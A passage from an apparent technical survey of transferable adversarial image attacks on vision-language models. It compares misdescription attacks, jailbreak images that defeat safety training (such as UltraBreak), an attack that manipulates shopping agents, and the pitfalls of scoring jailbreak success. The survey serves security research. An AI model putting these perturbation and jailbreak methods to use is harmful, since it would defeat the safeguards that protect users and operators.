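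|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.1 | 2.2 | 21.8 | 53.8 | 56.8 | 72.3 | 76.5 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.1 | 1.3 | 20.3 | 51.9 | 56.6 | 70.9 | 74.0 | 85.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 23.1 | 59.4 | 63.4 | 78.7 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 0.3 | 3.0 | 30.9 | 66.6 | 71.7 | 81.7 | 83.1 | 88.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.1 | 1.8 | 26.1 | 63.1 | 65.9 | 77.6 | 83.9 | 89.5 |
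| InternVL3-78B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 20.7 | 43.1 | 48.2 | 65.3 | 78.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.9 | 29.1 | 68.1 | 71.2 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 27.6 | 36.9 | 38.3 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 12.3 | 44.2 | 46.9 | 63.0 | 72.9 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 27.9 | 32.1 | 43.8 | 62.5 | 70.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 30.4 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 64.5 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
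| Claude 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 32.2 | 52.7 | 59.1 | 70.2 | 72.4 | 76.5 |

PRAF-Attack leads MPCAttack, the next best, by 6 to 12 points on the open models. On the commercial models, its lead ranges from 22.5 points on GPT-5.4 to 2.1 points on Claude 4.6, and the lead on Claude is small enough to be chance. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL was about as vulnerable as the 7-billion-parameter version, so a larger language model apparently gives little protection when the attack works through the image encoder.

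PRAF-Attack also does fairly well against defences. On four of the open models, its average success rate fell from 88.6 to 70.1 percent after JPEG compression and to 42.7 percent after DiffPure. Wang and colleagues credit the staged targets and layer matching, which they think embed the target's structure more deeply. But MPCAttack, which has neither, kept about the same share of its success rate, falling from 81.8 to 67.8 and 37.9 percent. M-Attack fell from 60.7 to 40.8 and 13.8 percent. PRAF-Attack and MPCAttack use the same five surrogates, and this larger ensemble could explain much of their robustness compared with M-Attack.

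### How much the stages add

Wang and colleagues removed one part at a time and tested each version on 100 image pairs. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Version | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.6-13B | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 92 | 94 | 69 | 76 | 76 | 81.4 |
| Without staged resolutions | 88 | 93 | 68 | 70 | 69 | 77.6 |
| Without the patch filter | 86 | 90 | 64 | 73 | 68 | 76.2 |
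| Without layer selection | 77 | 90 | 36 | 51 | 60 | 62.8 |

On average, the stages add 3.8 percentage points to the success rate, the patch filter adds 5.2 and layer selection adds 18.6. The gain from the stages equals 19 more successes in 500 answers. The stages help on all five models, but all five were tested on the same 100 images, so these are not five independent tests. If the version without layer selection uses no intermediate layers, it also loses the patch matching within them, and the 18.6 points are the combined effect of layer selection and patch matching.

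These 100 pairs were easier than average. On the full set of 1,000, PRAF-Attack averaged 75.0 percent on the same five models, compared with 65.5 percent for MPCAttack. If the stages add about four points there too, PRAF-Attack would still lead without them. It would probably fall behind without layer selection.

Wang and colleagues separately tested the ensemble, which the ablation doesn't include, by also giving the two extra surrogates to three of the older attacks. The results are averages over the six open models, calculated from the published rates.

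| Attack | Usual surrogates, % | With InternVL3-1B and DINOv2, % |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 56.3 | 68.1 |
| FOA-Attack | 60.4 | 72.5 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 74.4 | 78.7 |
| MPCAttack | – | 79.9 |
| PRAF-Attack | – | 87.7 |

The extra surrogates add 4 to 12 points, at least as much as the staged resolutions. They account for more than a third of PRAF-Attack's lead over M-Attack, which shrinks from 31 points to 20 when M-Attack uses them too. Part of the benefit may come from similarity between the surrogate and victim models. M-Attack gained 23 points on InternVL3-78B, a larger model in the same family as the new surrogate InternVL3-1B, but only 8 to 11 on the other five models.

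### MPCAttack and its joined features

The five-surrogate ensemble comes from MPCAttack, which Li, Xu and colleagues published two months before PRAF-Attack. Its blend weights the image embedding at 60 percent and the caption embedding at 40 percent. The attack isn't chained, because it never captions the adversarial image.

Li, Xu and colleagues divide the surrogates into three families by their training (the CLIP models, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2). They join the three families' features into one vector and argue that this coordinates the surrogates better than separate objectives do. But they first scale each family's features to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two joined vectors is the average of the three families' similarities, which makes the joining step equivalent to ordinary ensemble averaging.

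What differs more from M-Attack is the loss. Let s be the adversarial image's similarity to the target and c its similarity to the clean image. The published loss is

L = −log [ exp(s/(ωτ)) / (exp(s/τ) + exp(c/τ)) ],

with ω = 2 and τ = 0.2. This formula probably contains a mistake. If p is the target's share of the denominator, exp(s/τ) / (exp(s/τ) + exp(c/τ)), the pull towards the target has strength (1/ω − p)/τ. With ω = 2, it becomes a push away from the target as soon as s exceeds c.

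If ω multiplies s instead of dividing it, the strength is (ω − p)/τ, and at ω = 2 the pull never reverses. The MPCAttack experiments support this corrected formula. Reducing ω to 0.5 cut targeted success on InternVL3-8B from 91.3 to 36.9 percent, while untargeted success stayed above 99 percent. The corrected formula predicts such a drop because at ω = 0.5 the pull reverses once p exceeds 0.5, whereas the printed formula would give a steady pull.

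In the corrected version, the push away from the clean image has strength (1 − p)/τ. It starts at about half the strength of the pull and fades as the image approaches the target. Chain of Attack also pushes away from the clean image, but with a fixed weight.

MPCAttack has a modest advantage over FOA-Attack when both use the same surrogates. On four open models, MPCAttack averaged 63.3 percent, while FOA-Attack averaged 48.6 percent with its usual three surrogates and 58.1 percent with MPCAttack's ensemble. Most of the remaining gap came from GLM-4.1V-Thinking, and the two attacks were level on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

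The absolute success rates in this paper need some caution, because M-Attack succeeded on 17.3 percent of pairs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B here, compared with 53.8 percent in the PRAF-Attack paper and 52.6 percent in the FOA-Attack experiments. All three use a cut-off of 0.5, so the difference may come from the choice of image pairs or how the victim model was run.

### Chain of Attack on models from 2025 and 2026

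Three groups have tested Chain of Attack on recent models, and all found targeted success rates close to zero. The rate never exceeded 0.3 percent in the PRAF-Attack paper, and Li, Xu and colleagues found the same on eight mostly different models. In their September 2026 paper on O-Attack, Nie and colleagues found average rates of 0.6 percent on ten frontier models and 0.5 percent on fourteen others, with a high of 1.8 percent on GPT-5.4.

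Chain of Attack usually doesn't change the answer much. Li, Xu and colleagues also counted untargeted successes, where the descriptions of the adversarial and clean images score below 0.5 for similarity. Chain of Attack had success rates of 7 to 19 percent on the four open models, compared with 54 to 95 percent for M-Attack.

The main reason can't be that newer models are harder to mislead, though they may be. Chain of Attack reached the target in 0.1 percent of cases even on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, one of these four victims, which Xie and colleagues had also used in the original paper.

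A small budget isn't the reason either, since the PRAF-Attack comparison gave Chain of Attack twice its original budget.

Surrogates are a more likely cause. Chain of Attack used one CLIP model and PRAF-Attack five surrogates, so the gap between them says little about captions or stages. Neither of the equal-surrogate tests included Chain of Attack. Two other results suggest that having a single surrogate is not the whole explanation:

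- With one CLIP model instead of its usual three, O-Attack still averaged 60.0 percent on six commercial models, where Chain of Attack averaged 0.7.
- In the FOA-Attack experiments, plain matching to a target picture with one large CLIP model reached 46.3 percent on LLaVA-1.5, without crops or captions.

Chain of Attack uses a much smaller CLIP model than the FOA-Attack experiments, which may explain some of the difference. A direct test would be to run Chain of Attack with PRAF-Attack's surrogates and crops, once with a new caption at every step and once with the first caption throughout.

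### SGHA-Attack and the opposite ranking

In the SGHA-Attack experiments from February 2026, Chain of Attack beat M-Attack on all six open victim models. On BLIP-2, Wang, Luo and colleagues measured 80.2 percent for Chain of Attack and 9.9 percent for M-Attack. Their baselines were the two AttackVLM objectives, Chain of Attack, M-Attack, AdvDiffVLM and two attacks adapted from image classification. The victims, which ranged from UniDiffuser to LLaVA-NeXT, were all older than most of those in the PRAF-Attack comparison.

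The test suited Chain of Attack. It used that method's original settings, ε = 8 and 100 steps, which are half the perturbation budget and a third of the steps M-Attack normally uses. The surrogates probably also matched the victims' encoders, in which case M-Attack's crops would have helped little.

The same paper shows that the ranking of attacks depends on the victim model. MF-ii, which matches one generated picture, beat M-Attack on all six open models. Wang, Luo and colleagues then tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, whose encoders are unknown, using three CLIP surrogates and 100 pairs. On these models, MF-ii never reached the target, even at ε = 16, while M-Attack succeeded in 47, 45 and 7 percent of cases. They did not include Chain of Attack in this test, but it would probably have failed too, since it usually scores close to MF-ii in their results.

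To get its five target pictures, SGHA-Attack generates a pool of pictures from the caption and keeps the five most similar to the caption, as measured by the surrogate. More similar pictures get more weight, but by the published formula the weights are almost equal. A difference of 0.1 in similarity changes the weight by only about 2 percent. The attack also matches three intermediate layers from the encoder's later half, using their summary vectors and the averages of their patch vectors.

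In the ablation, every version keeps the basic caption objective, MF-it. The figures are targeted success rates in percent.

| Added to the caption objective | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.2 | 70.6 | 27.6 |
| Five pictures, final embedding | 83.2 | 83.3 | 66.1 |
| The pictures' intermediate features | 84.9 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| Text features at intermediate layers | 78.2 | 83.3 | 62.6 |
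| Pictures at both levels | 88.8 | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| Pictures at both levels and text at intermediate layers | 89.4 | 94.7 | 96.4 |

Intermediate layers matter most on LLaVA, where adding them to an attack that uses pictures raises success from 66.1 to 96.2 percent. This is consistent with LLaVA's use of patch vectors. Text at the intermediate layers helps a lot without pictures, but changes success by at most one percentage point when pictures are used at both levels. Every version in the table includes the caption objective, so the table doesn't show whether the full attack needs text at all.

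Wang, Luo and colleagues combined their method with M-Attack's framework to attack the three commercial models. At ε = 16, the combination raised the targeted success rate from 47 to 79 percent on GPT-4o, from 45 to 67 percent on Gemini 2.0 and from 7 to 26 percent on Claude 3.5.

### O-Attack, where text and layers work together

Nie and colleagues compared O-Attack with all of PRAF-Attack's baselines except AdvDiffVLM, but not with PRAF-Attack itself. They again used 1,000 pairs, ε = 16 and a cut-off of 0.5. Chain of Attack had the lowest average, as in the PRAF-Attack comparison.

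Before designing the attack, the researchers looked for layers that different models share. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of images. It ignores rotations of the vectors, so it can compare models with different internal coordinates. On 1,000 COCO pairs, CLIP's image and text encoders were aligned over several late layers, not just the last. Some of the closest matches between a surrogate and a victim were also before the last layer. This independently helps explain why PRAF-Attack and SGHA-Attack gain so much from intermediate layers.

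The ablation covers six of the ten frontier models, on which the full attack averaged 81.4 percent and M-Attack 39.7 percent. Dropout here means switching off random parts of the surrogates at each step.

| Late layers | Captions | Dropout | Average success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 59.8 |
| No | Yes | No | 60.7 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 64.2 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 71.2 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.4 |

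Captions add 0.9 points alone but 17.2 when the attack also has late layers and dropout. The late layers add 10.5 points to the version with captions. Some of these differences may be noise. The reduced versions have whole-number rates on every model, which suggests they were tested on 100 pairs, while the full attack's rates come from the main test.

The form of the text objective may explain why captions help here. SGHA-Attack only pulls the image towards the target caption. O-Attack uses the difference between two similarities:

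(similarity to a target caption) − (similarity to a caption of the clean image).

Moving the image across CLIP's modality gap raises both similarities by about the same amount, so the difference between them hardly changes. The attack therefore gains little from this movement, which made caption targets less effective in Sawai and Zhou's experiments. Nie and colleagues do not make or test this argument.

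O-Attack has one schedule that resembles PRAF-Attack's stages. Dropout starts low and increases, so the surrogates vary more towards the end. Reversing this order lowered average success from 81.4 to 75.8 percent. Two other increasing schedules did even worse, at 72.7 and 74.0 percent, so the amount of dropout seems to matter at least as much as whether it rises or falls.

The adversarial images also mislead models on tasks other than captioning. When the same six models answered a set of questions about photographs, their average accuracy fell from 60.7 percent on clean images to 16.1 percent on adversarial ones. More reasoning before answering did not reliably help. O-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 64 percent of cases without reasoning and 70 percent with high reasoning effort.

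On the three models that both papers tested, O-Attack's success rates are 11 to 16 points above PRAF-Attack's, although O-Attack uses three surrogates and PRAF-Attack uses five. But MPCAttack, which both papers also tested, scored higher in the O-Attack experiments too, by 5 points on GPT-5.4, 10 on Claude 4.6 and 15 on Gemini 3.1. Allowing for these differences, O-Attack clearly leads only on GPT-5.4, by about 11 points.

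## Transfer of attacks meant to produce toxic text, and how it is scored

An attack that makes a VLM describe a stingray as a teddy bear only has to mislead the image encoder. An attack meant to produce harmful text also has to overcome the language model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Researchers call an input that does this a jailbreak. Images that jailbreak one VLM have transferred to other VLMs much less reliably than images that make it misdescribe a scene. Jailbreak success rates are also harder to interpret, because many VLMs answer some harmful requests without any attack.

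### Why harmful text is a harder target

The attacks covered so far move an image's embedding towards that of a picture or caption of the target scene. An image can't depict a model's failure to refuse, so attacks meant to produce toxic text need another objective. Attackers usually make harmful answers more probable, using gradients that pass back through the surrogate's language model, connector and image encoder, and the perturbation can overfit to any of these three components.

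Victim models vary in the strength of their safety training. Vicuna, the language model in MiniGPT-4, never had any, and turning a safety-trained language model into a VLM can unintentionally weaken that safety training. An attack on such models may appear to defeat safeguards that were already weak or absent.

Chain of Attack warns in its abstract that attackers could make VLMs produce toxic content. But Xie and colleagues used ordinary photograph captions as targets, so their results measure only whether VLMs misdescribe images.

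### A large search for transferable jailbreak images

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they built. Most came from Prismatic, a suite of VLMs that combine different encoders, language models and training data, so the researchers could vary one component at a time.

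They looked for universal images, where a single image makes a model answer many different harmful requests. For a set of requests qᵢ with harmful answers aᵢ, the attacker chooses the image x that minimises

−Σᵢ Σⱼ log pⱼ(aᵢ | qᵢ, x),

where pⱼ is the probability that surrogate j assigns to the answer. The image could be anything, with no perturbation budget to keep it close to a photograph. This gave the attacker more freedom than in the misdescription attacks.

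Schaeffer and colleagues measured success on requests that they had not used to build the image. They used the loss described above and ratings from Claude 3 Opus, which scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how harmful and how useful to the user it was. They then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 100 percent.

Researchers attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. Every attack succeeded within 500 gradient steps on the model it was optimized on, whether or not the language model had had safety training. None transferred to another VLM, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. When the researchers attacked three ensembles of eight VLMs each, every image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble, in about as many steps as a single model needed, but no model outside it.

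### Exceptions among near-identical models

Attacks partly transferred when the surrogate and the victim were almost the same model. In one test, four VLMs started from identical weights, including the connector's random initialization, and three were trained on additional data. An attack image computed on the fourth, the surrogate, raised the other three models' harmfulness scores from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The surrogate itself scored about 87.5 percent.

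Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. The researchers made an attack image using a VLM that had completed one pass through its training data, then tested the image on the same VLM after more passes. After three passes, the score was about 40 percent, compared with roughly 30 percent without an attack.

Ensembles did help when they consisted of models closely related to the victim. With eight such surrogates, transfer came close to the maximum possible score on every victim but one. No attack transferred to that victim. It had the same starting weights as the others, but its developers had trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model.

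Few attackers would have eight near-copies of the model they are targeting. The risk is more realistic for an operator who lightly fine-tunes a public model, because other versions of that model may also be public.

### Connectors and the freedom of pixels

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the connector blocks transfer, because training it differently was enough to stop the attack. They also suggest that there are so many possible images that PGD-like methods can easily find one that works only on the surrogates. A 512-by-512 image has about 10^2,000,000 possible inputs, while a text attack with 20 tokens has roughly 10^100.

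The number of possible images can't fully explain why these attacks transfer poorly, since attacks on image classifiers have just as many to choose from and often transfer. It may matter more when the objective is computed through a language model and its connector, because the attack can then exploit many quirks specific to that model.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues later found more evidence for the role of the connector. They optimised adversarial text on two Prismatic VLMs at a time and tested it on 14 others. Success ranged from 0 to 100 percent and tended to be higher when the victim had the same language model as a surrogate. The type of image encoder made little difference. They then bypassed the encoder and connector by optimising the vectors that the language model receives in place of an image. These attacks transferred, so the language models share weaknesses that image-based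 attacks fail to exploit. However, an attacker who can only supply an image cannot set those vectors directly.

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) reports that jailbreak images also did not transfer in its tests on Chameleon, a VLM that has no separate connector and processes image and text tokens in one network. *FORCE* (2025) attributes poor transfer to the attack's reliance on model-specific features in the early layers and on image frequencies that carry little meaning, and proposes a way to reduce that reliance.

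### UltraBreak, a partial counterexample

Cui, Li and colleagues did obtain transfer from a single surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B, in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026). Their attack, UltraBreak, favours smooth patterns that still work when the image moves or rotates, and rewards answers with the intended meaning, even if the wording differs. The resulting pattern is visible, unlike the faint perturbations in the misdescription attacks.

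UltraBreak also adds guiding text to each request, so the image is only part of the attack. The table shows success rates in percent on AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests.

| Victim | No attack | Guiding text, no image | Guiding text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |

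On LLaVA-1.6, the guiding text accounts for nearly all of the effect. On the other three models, the image raises the average from about 4 to 46 percent. This is good evidence of transfer, although a control with the guiding text and an ordinary image would have made it stronger.

The ablation supports the idea that leaving the image unrestricted is part of the problem. Without the restrictions, average success on these four models was 29.9 percent, only about four points above the guiding text alone. The full attack averaged 57.6 percent.

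UltraBreak transferred weakly to larger commercial models. It raised the success rate from 24 to 26 percent on GPT-5, since superseded, but lowered it from 30 to 20 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the models' size, since transfer also declined in larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL. M-Attack and its successors, which try to make commercial models misdescribe images, succeed far more often. This suggests that safety training is a substantial extra obstacle, though the two kinds of attack differ in many other ways.

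### Toxicity rates across three older VLMs

Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, report much stronger transfer, but they measure toxic output instead. They craft an image using gradients estimated from one model's outputs, then give it to other models. These models continue 1,225 sentence fragments chosen to provoke toxic language. Two automatic classifiers, Perspective API and Detoxify, score each continuation for six attributes, including profanity, threats and attacks on identity. A continuation counts as toxic if any score exceeds 0.5.

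The abstract gives an "attack success rate" of 64.18 percent for images computed on MiniGPT-4 and tested on InstructBLIP. This rate is the percentage of answers that were toxic, and it was already 34.2 percent when InstructBLIP was given a clean image. The 64.18 percent is also the highest result from four perturbation budgets, and an attacker could not tell which budget worked best without seeing InstructBLIP's answers. The next table gives the percentage of toxic answers at a single budget, ε = 16.

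| Victim | Classifier | Clean image | Image from MiniGPT-4 | Image from InstructBLIP | Image from LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Perspective API | 34.8 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 47.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Detoxify | 29.1 | 38.9 | 38.0 | 39.5 |
| InstructBLIP | Perspective API | 34.2 | 56.6 | 55.5 | 56.8 |
| InstructBLIP | Detoxify | 36.4 | 55.0 | 54.2 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA | Perspective API | 9.2 | 60.3 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
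| LLaVA | Detoxify | 6.4 | 52.6 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

Both classifiers show a rise in toxicity. Oddly, it hardly matters which model produced the image. An attack normally works best on the model that produced it, but here each victim model's toxicity rate varies by less than two percentage points across the three source models. In an earlier white-box attack that Guan and colleagues use for comparison, LLaVA's toxicity rate was 52.3 percent with its own images and about 20 percent with images from the other two models.

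Almost any disturbance of the image might have the same effect, or the runs with clean images may have differed in some other way. The paper has no random-noise control to separate these explanations. When the size of the perturbation is not limited, the source model does matter on MiniGPT-4. The image made on MiniGPT-4 itself gave 54.1 percent, while those made on InstructBLIP and LLaVA gave 38.2 and 35.8 percent, close to the rate for clean images.

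A toxic continuation also does not have to be a useful answer to a harmful request. In the 64.18 percent result, half the answers contained profanity, and only 7.2 percent contained threats. Guan and colleagues also had people assess answers to AdvBench requests, but only for direct attacks on each model, so the transfer results rely only on the two classifiers.

### When CLIP matching does worse than no attack

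*Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Cao and colleagues, August 2026) compares plain CLIP matching with a method that tries to separate an image's meaning from its visual style and steers only the meaning. On MiniGPT-4, a GPT-4 judge counted 18.2 percent of answers as successful for the plain attack and 60.0 percent for the full method. Judging by these figures alone, text guidance appears to more than triple success.

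The controls change the picture.

| Image given to MiniGPT-4 | Success rate, % |
|---|---|
| Clean picture | 45.0 |
| Clean picture with random noise | 46.0 |
| Plain CLIP matching | 18.2 |
| Full text-anchored method | 60.0 |

When a request comes without an image, the researchers generate the clean picture from the request itself, so the picture may already encourage a relevant answer. The full method raises the clean picture's success rate by 15 points, while plain matching lowers it by 27. Plain matching's low score is therefore little evidence of how hard MiniGPT-4 is to jailbreak. The perturbation may make the picture, and with it the request, harder to interpret.

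The comparison uses 40 requests. If each rate comes from one answer per request, its standard error is about eight points, so the 15-point gain is rather uncertain. Li, Cao and colleagues describe the 60.0 percent as an average over three benchmarks, but their main results for MiniGPT-4 are 75.0, 60.0 and 76.0, which average 70.3. The 60.0 matches only one benchmark's result, so calling it an average is probably a mistake.

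With other surrogates, the full method reached 55.0 percent (BLIP) and 50.0 percent (SigLIP). These results are closer to the clean picture's 45.0 percent, assuming that this test also used MiniGPT-4.

### What each measure misses

Toxicity classifiers check the answer for offensive language. Refusal matching searches the answer for stock refusal phrases, such as apologies, and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. A harmfulness judge is a language model that is used to assess whether the answer helps with the harmful request.

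Suppose a user asks for a message that tricks people into revealing their bank passwords. The table shows how each measure would score four possible answers if it applied its rule correctly.

| Answer | Toxicity classifier | Refusal matching | Harmfulness judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite, convincing scam message | Not toxic | Success | Success |
| Insults, with no help | Toxic | Success | Failure |
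| An apology, then the complete message | Not toxic | Failure | Success |
| A description of the image that ignores the request | Not toxic | Success | Failure |

The polite message is the most dangerous answer, but the toxicity classifier does not flag it. The insults are unpleasant but useless for the scam, yet two of the three measures count them as a successful attack.

Published results show similar disagreements. Li, Cao and colleagues used all three kinds of measure to score several attacks on InstructBLIP with the MM-SafetyBench benchmark. FigStep, HADES and MML are older attacks that convey harmful requests partly through the image.

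| Attack | Refusal matching, % | GPT-4 judge, % | Mean toxicity, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 68.5 | 30.5 | 0.39 |
| HADES | 80.5 | 78.5 | 0.36 |
| MML | 56.5 | 50.0 | 0.45 |
| Text-anchored method | 81.5 | 80.0 | 0.61 |

The text-anchored method ranks first on every measure, but the order of the three older attacks depends on the measure. Of the three, HADES has the highest judged success and the lowest toxicity. More than half of the FigStep answers that passed refusal matching did not count as harmful help.

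Refusal matching may also explain why the results of Schaeffer and colleagues appear to contradict an earlier report of transferable jailbreak images by Niu and colleagues. Niu and colleagues counted any answer that didn't begin with a listed refusal phrase as a success, so an image that made the victim model produce nonsense would also count.

### How far to trust a judge

Harmfulness judges come closest to measuring what matters, but they also make mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues tried two specialised classifiers, LlamaGuard 2 and one from the HarmBench project, and dropped both because their verdicts often differed from the researchers' own. Cui and colleagues used a HarmBench classifier for UltraBreak's main results and also ran StrongREJECT, which grades answers from 0 to 1 on how specific and convincing they are. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the average grade rose from 0.02 without an attack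 to 0.55 with UltraBreak, so the transfer result does not depend on one judge.

Li, Cao and colleagues checked their GPT-4 judge against two other language models and the majority vote of five volunteers. The success rate was 65 percent according to Qwen3, 68 percent according to DeepSeek and 77 percent according to the volunteers. GPT-4 also judged many attacks successful, and the researchers sensibly treat its rate only as an automatic estimate.

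Two judges can report similar totals and still disagree about individual answers. If people count 77 of 100 answers as successes and Qwen3 counts 65, they could agree on anywhere from 42 to 88 answers. Li, Cao and colleagues do not report agreement per answer. They also don't report the human success rate for clean images, so the vote can't confirm the 15-point gain. Lenient volunteers might have raised the rates for both clean and attacked images.

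### Success rates without an attack

An attack's success rate includes harmful requests that the victim would have answered anyway. LLaVA-1.6 answered 80 percent of the harmful requests in SafeBench, another benchmark, without any attack, and 88 percent when Cui and colleagues attacked it with UltraBreak. Reporting only the second figure would make a small effect look like a near-total defeat of the model's safeguards.

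Subtracting the baseline can also reverse a comparison. Across five victim models, UltraBreak averaged a higher success rate on SafeBench (71.1 percent) than on AdvBench (52.2 percent), but it raised the rate more on AdvBench. The rates without an attack were 40.6 percent on SafeBench and 6.0 percent on AdvBench, so the gains were 30.5 and 46.2 points.

Dividing the gain by the largest possible gain, as with CLIP scores, gives 51 percent on SafeBench and 49 percent on AdvBench. These are net figures, since the attack may also turn some earlier successes into refusals. Reporting each request's result with and without the attack would show how many changed in each direction.

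The baseline needs the same requests, wording and number of attempts, with an ordinary image. Wording alone can change the result. On SafeBench, GLM-4.1V answered 46.0 percent of the plain requests but 7.6 percent when they came with UltraBreak's guiding text and no image.

Repeated attempts matter because VLMs usually choose their words partly at random. In a separate test, Guan and colleagues submitted each request ten times. They report in the main text that they averaged the results, but in the appendix they count a success if any of the ten answers is harmful. Under the second rule, an attack that draws a harmful answer 5 percent of the time would have a success rate of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

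Schaeffer and colleagues saw scores vary by about ten points between runs even without adversarial images. Niu and colleagues reported no baseline, and their success rate of about 25 percent on LLaVA was close to the rate Schaeffer and colleagues measured on their own VLMs without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated one of the published examples with no image, LLaVA gave almost the same harmful answer.

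## Victims with a different or adversarially trained image encoder

An attack computed on a surrogate's image encoder should work best when the victim's encoder is similar, and two papers from 2026 find that success falls when the encoders differ. Developers can also train an encoder to resist perturbations. This blocks most of the transfer in published tests but makes the VLM less accurate on ordinary images.

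### Changing the encoder

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) attacks shopping agents, which are VLMs that look at a screenshot of an online shop and choose where to click. Each of the 200 scenarios has one expensive item and one cheap one, and the user asks for the cheapest. The attack changes only the picture of the expensive item, with ε = 8, and succeeds if the agent clicks on that item. It raises the probability that the surrogates click on the item, and also moves the picture's embedding towards the average embedding of 500 cheap products, such as pens and plastic containers.

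| Victim's encoder | Success, % |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (reference) | 82 |
| EVA-CLIP | 52 |
| SigLIP | 45 |
| InternViT | 39 |

Qian and Kang call this comparison preliminary and describe the figures as "indicative supplementary checks". Caution is justified because the 82 percent figure equals their white-box result on an agent built on Qwen-VL, one of the surrogates. If the two figures come from the same run, the drop to 52 percent reflects the loss of white-box access as well as the change of encoder.

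The three lower rates are also close to the 50% expected from an agent that can no longer tell which item is cheaper and picks one of the two at random. The perturbation may therefore have confused these agents without making the expensive item look cheap.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, which changes the surrogate but keeps the same victim, LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14. The table compares the paper's own untargeted attack (GDA) with VT-Attack, an earlier one that disrupts the encoder's patch vectors. Both use 100 PGD steps and a nominal budget of ε = 8. A judge compares the victim's caption with the clean image and counts a success if the caption does not describe it.

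| Surrogate | VT-Attack, % | GDA, % |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, the victim's own encoder | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 28.4 | 36.6 |
| SigLIP | 28.4 | 34.2 |
| DINOv2 | 19.2 | 19.6 |

The attack's effect falls more steeply than these rates suggest, because the judge probably also rejects some captions of clean images. When DINOv2 was the surrogate for GDA, LLaVA's captions were as similar to the clean images as its ordinary captions were (0.316 and 0.315 by CLIP similarity), so the 19.6 percent is probably close to the rate without any attack. If that is the baseline, replacing the victim's encoder with a smaller CLIP model reduces GDA's effect from about 36 percentage points to 17.

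Stronger attacks depend less on a matching encoder, as M-Attack-V2's success on GPT-4o with two DINOv2 surrogates showed.

### Using text to choose where to perturb

GDA uses a caption of the clean image to decide which parts of the image to change. Zhang and colleagues chose this design after comparing maps of how much each image patch matters to different models. For each pair of maps, they took the top fifth of patches from each and divided the number of shared patches by the number in at least one of the two sets. They also calculated the rank correlation between the full maps. The caption map comes from Grad-ECLIP, which scores each patch by its contribution to the CLIP similarity between the image and its caption.

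| Maps compared | Overlap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA and its own encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| LLaVA and the caption map | 0.223 | 0.325 |
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| SigLIP and the caption map | 0.164 | 0.206 |

Two random fifths of an image's patches would share 4 percent of the patches and together cover 36 percent, an overlap of 0.111. LLaVA's map therefore matches its own encoder's map no better than chance, while its overlap with the caption map is twice as high. The caption map matches SigLIP's map hardly better than CLIP's ordinary attention map does, so the LLaVA result is the main support for the claim that regions tied to caption words are more stable across models. Grad-ECLIP also calculates importance differently from the other methods, so its use of text may not be the only reason for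 the better match.

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues hid part of each image. The victim's captions lost more of their original keywords when the researchers chose the hidden patches from the caption map than when they chose them at random. This is expected, since the map's patches show the things the caption names.

GDA first asks GPT-4o for a short caption, and Grad-ECLIP turns it into a relevance score Mᵢ for each pixel. If M̄ is the average score, the attacker may change pixel i by at most

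εᵢ = r·ε + (1 − r)·ε · Mᵢ/M̄.

PGD then pushes the image's embedding away from the caption's embedding, and every patch vector away from its original value. For each noun phrase in the caption, such as "a brown dog", a third term pushes the patches tied to that phrase away from their average clean vector. The caption and the map stay fixed, so GDA is not a chained attack.

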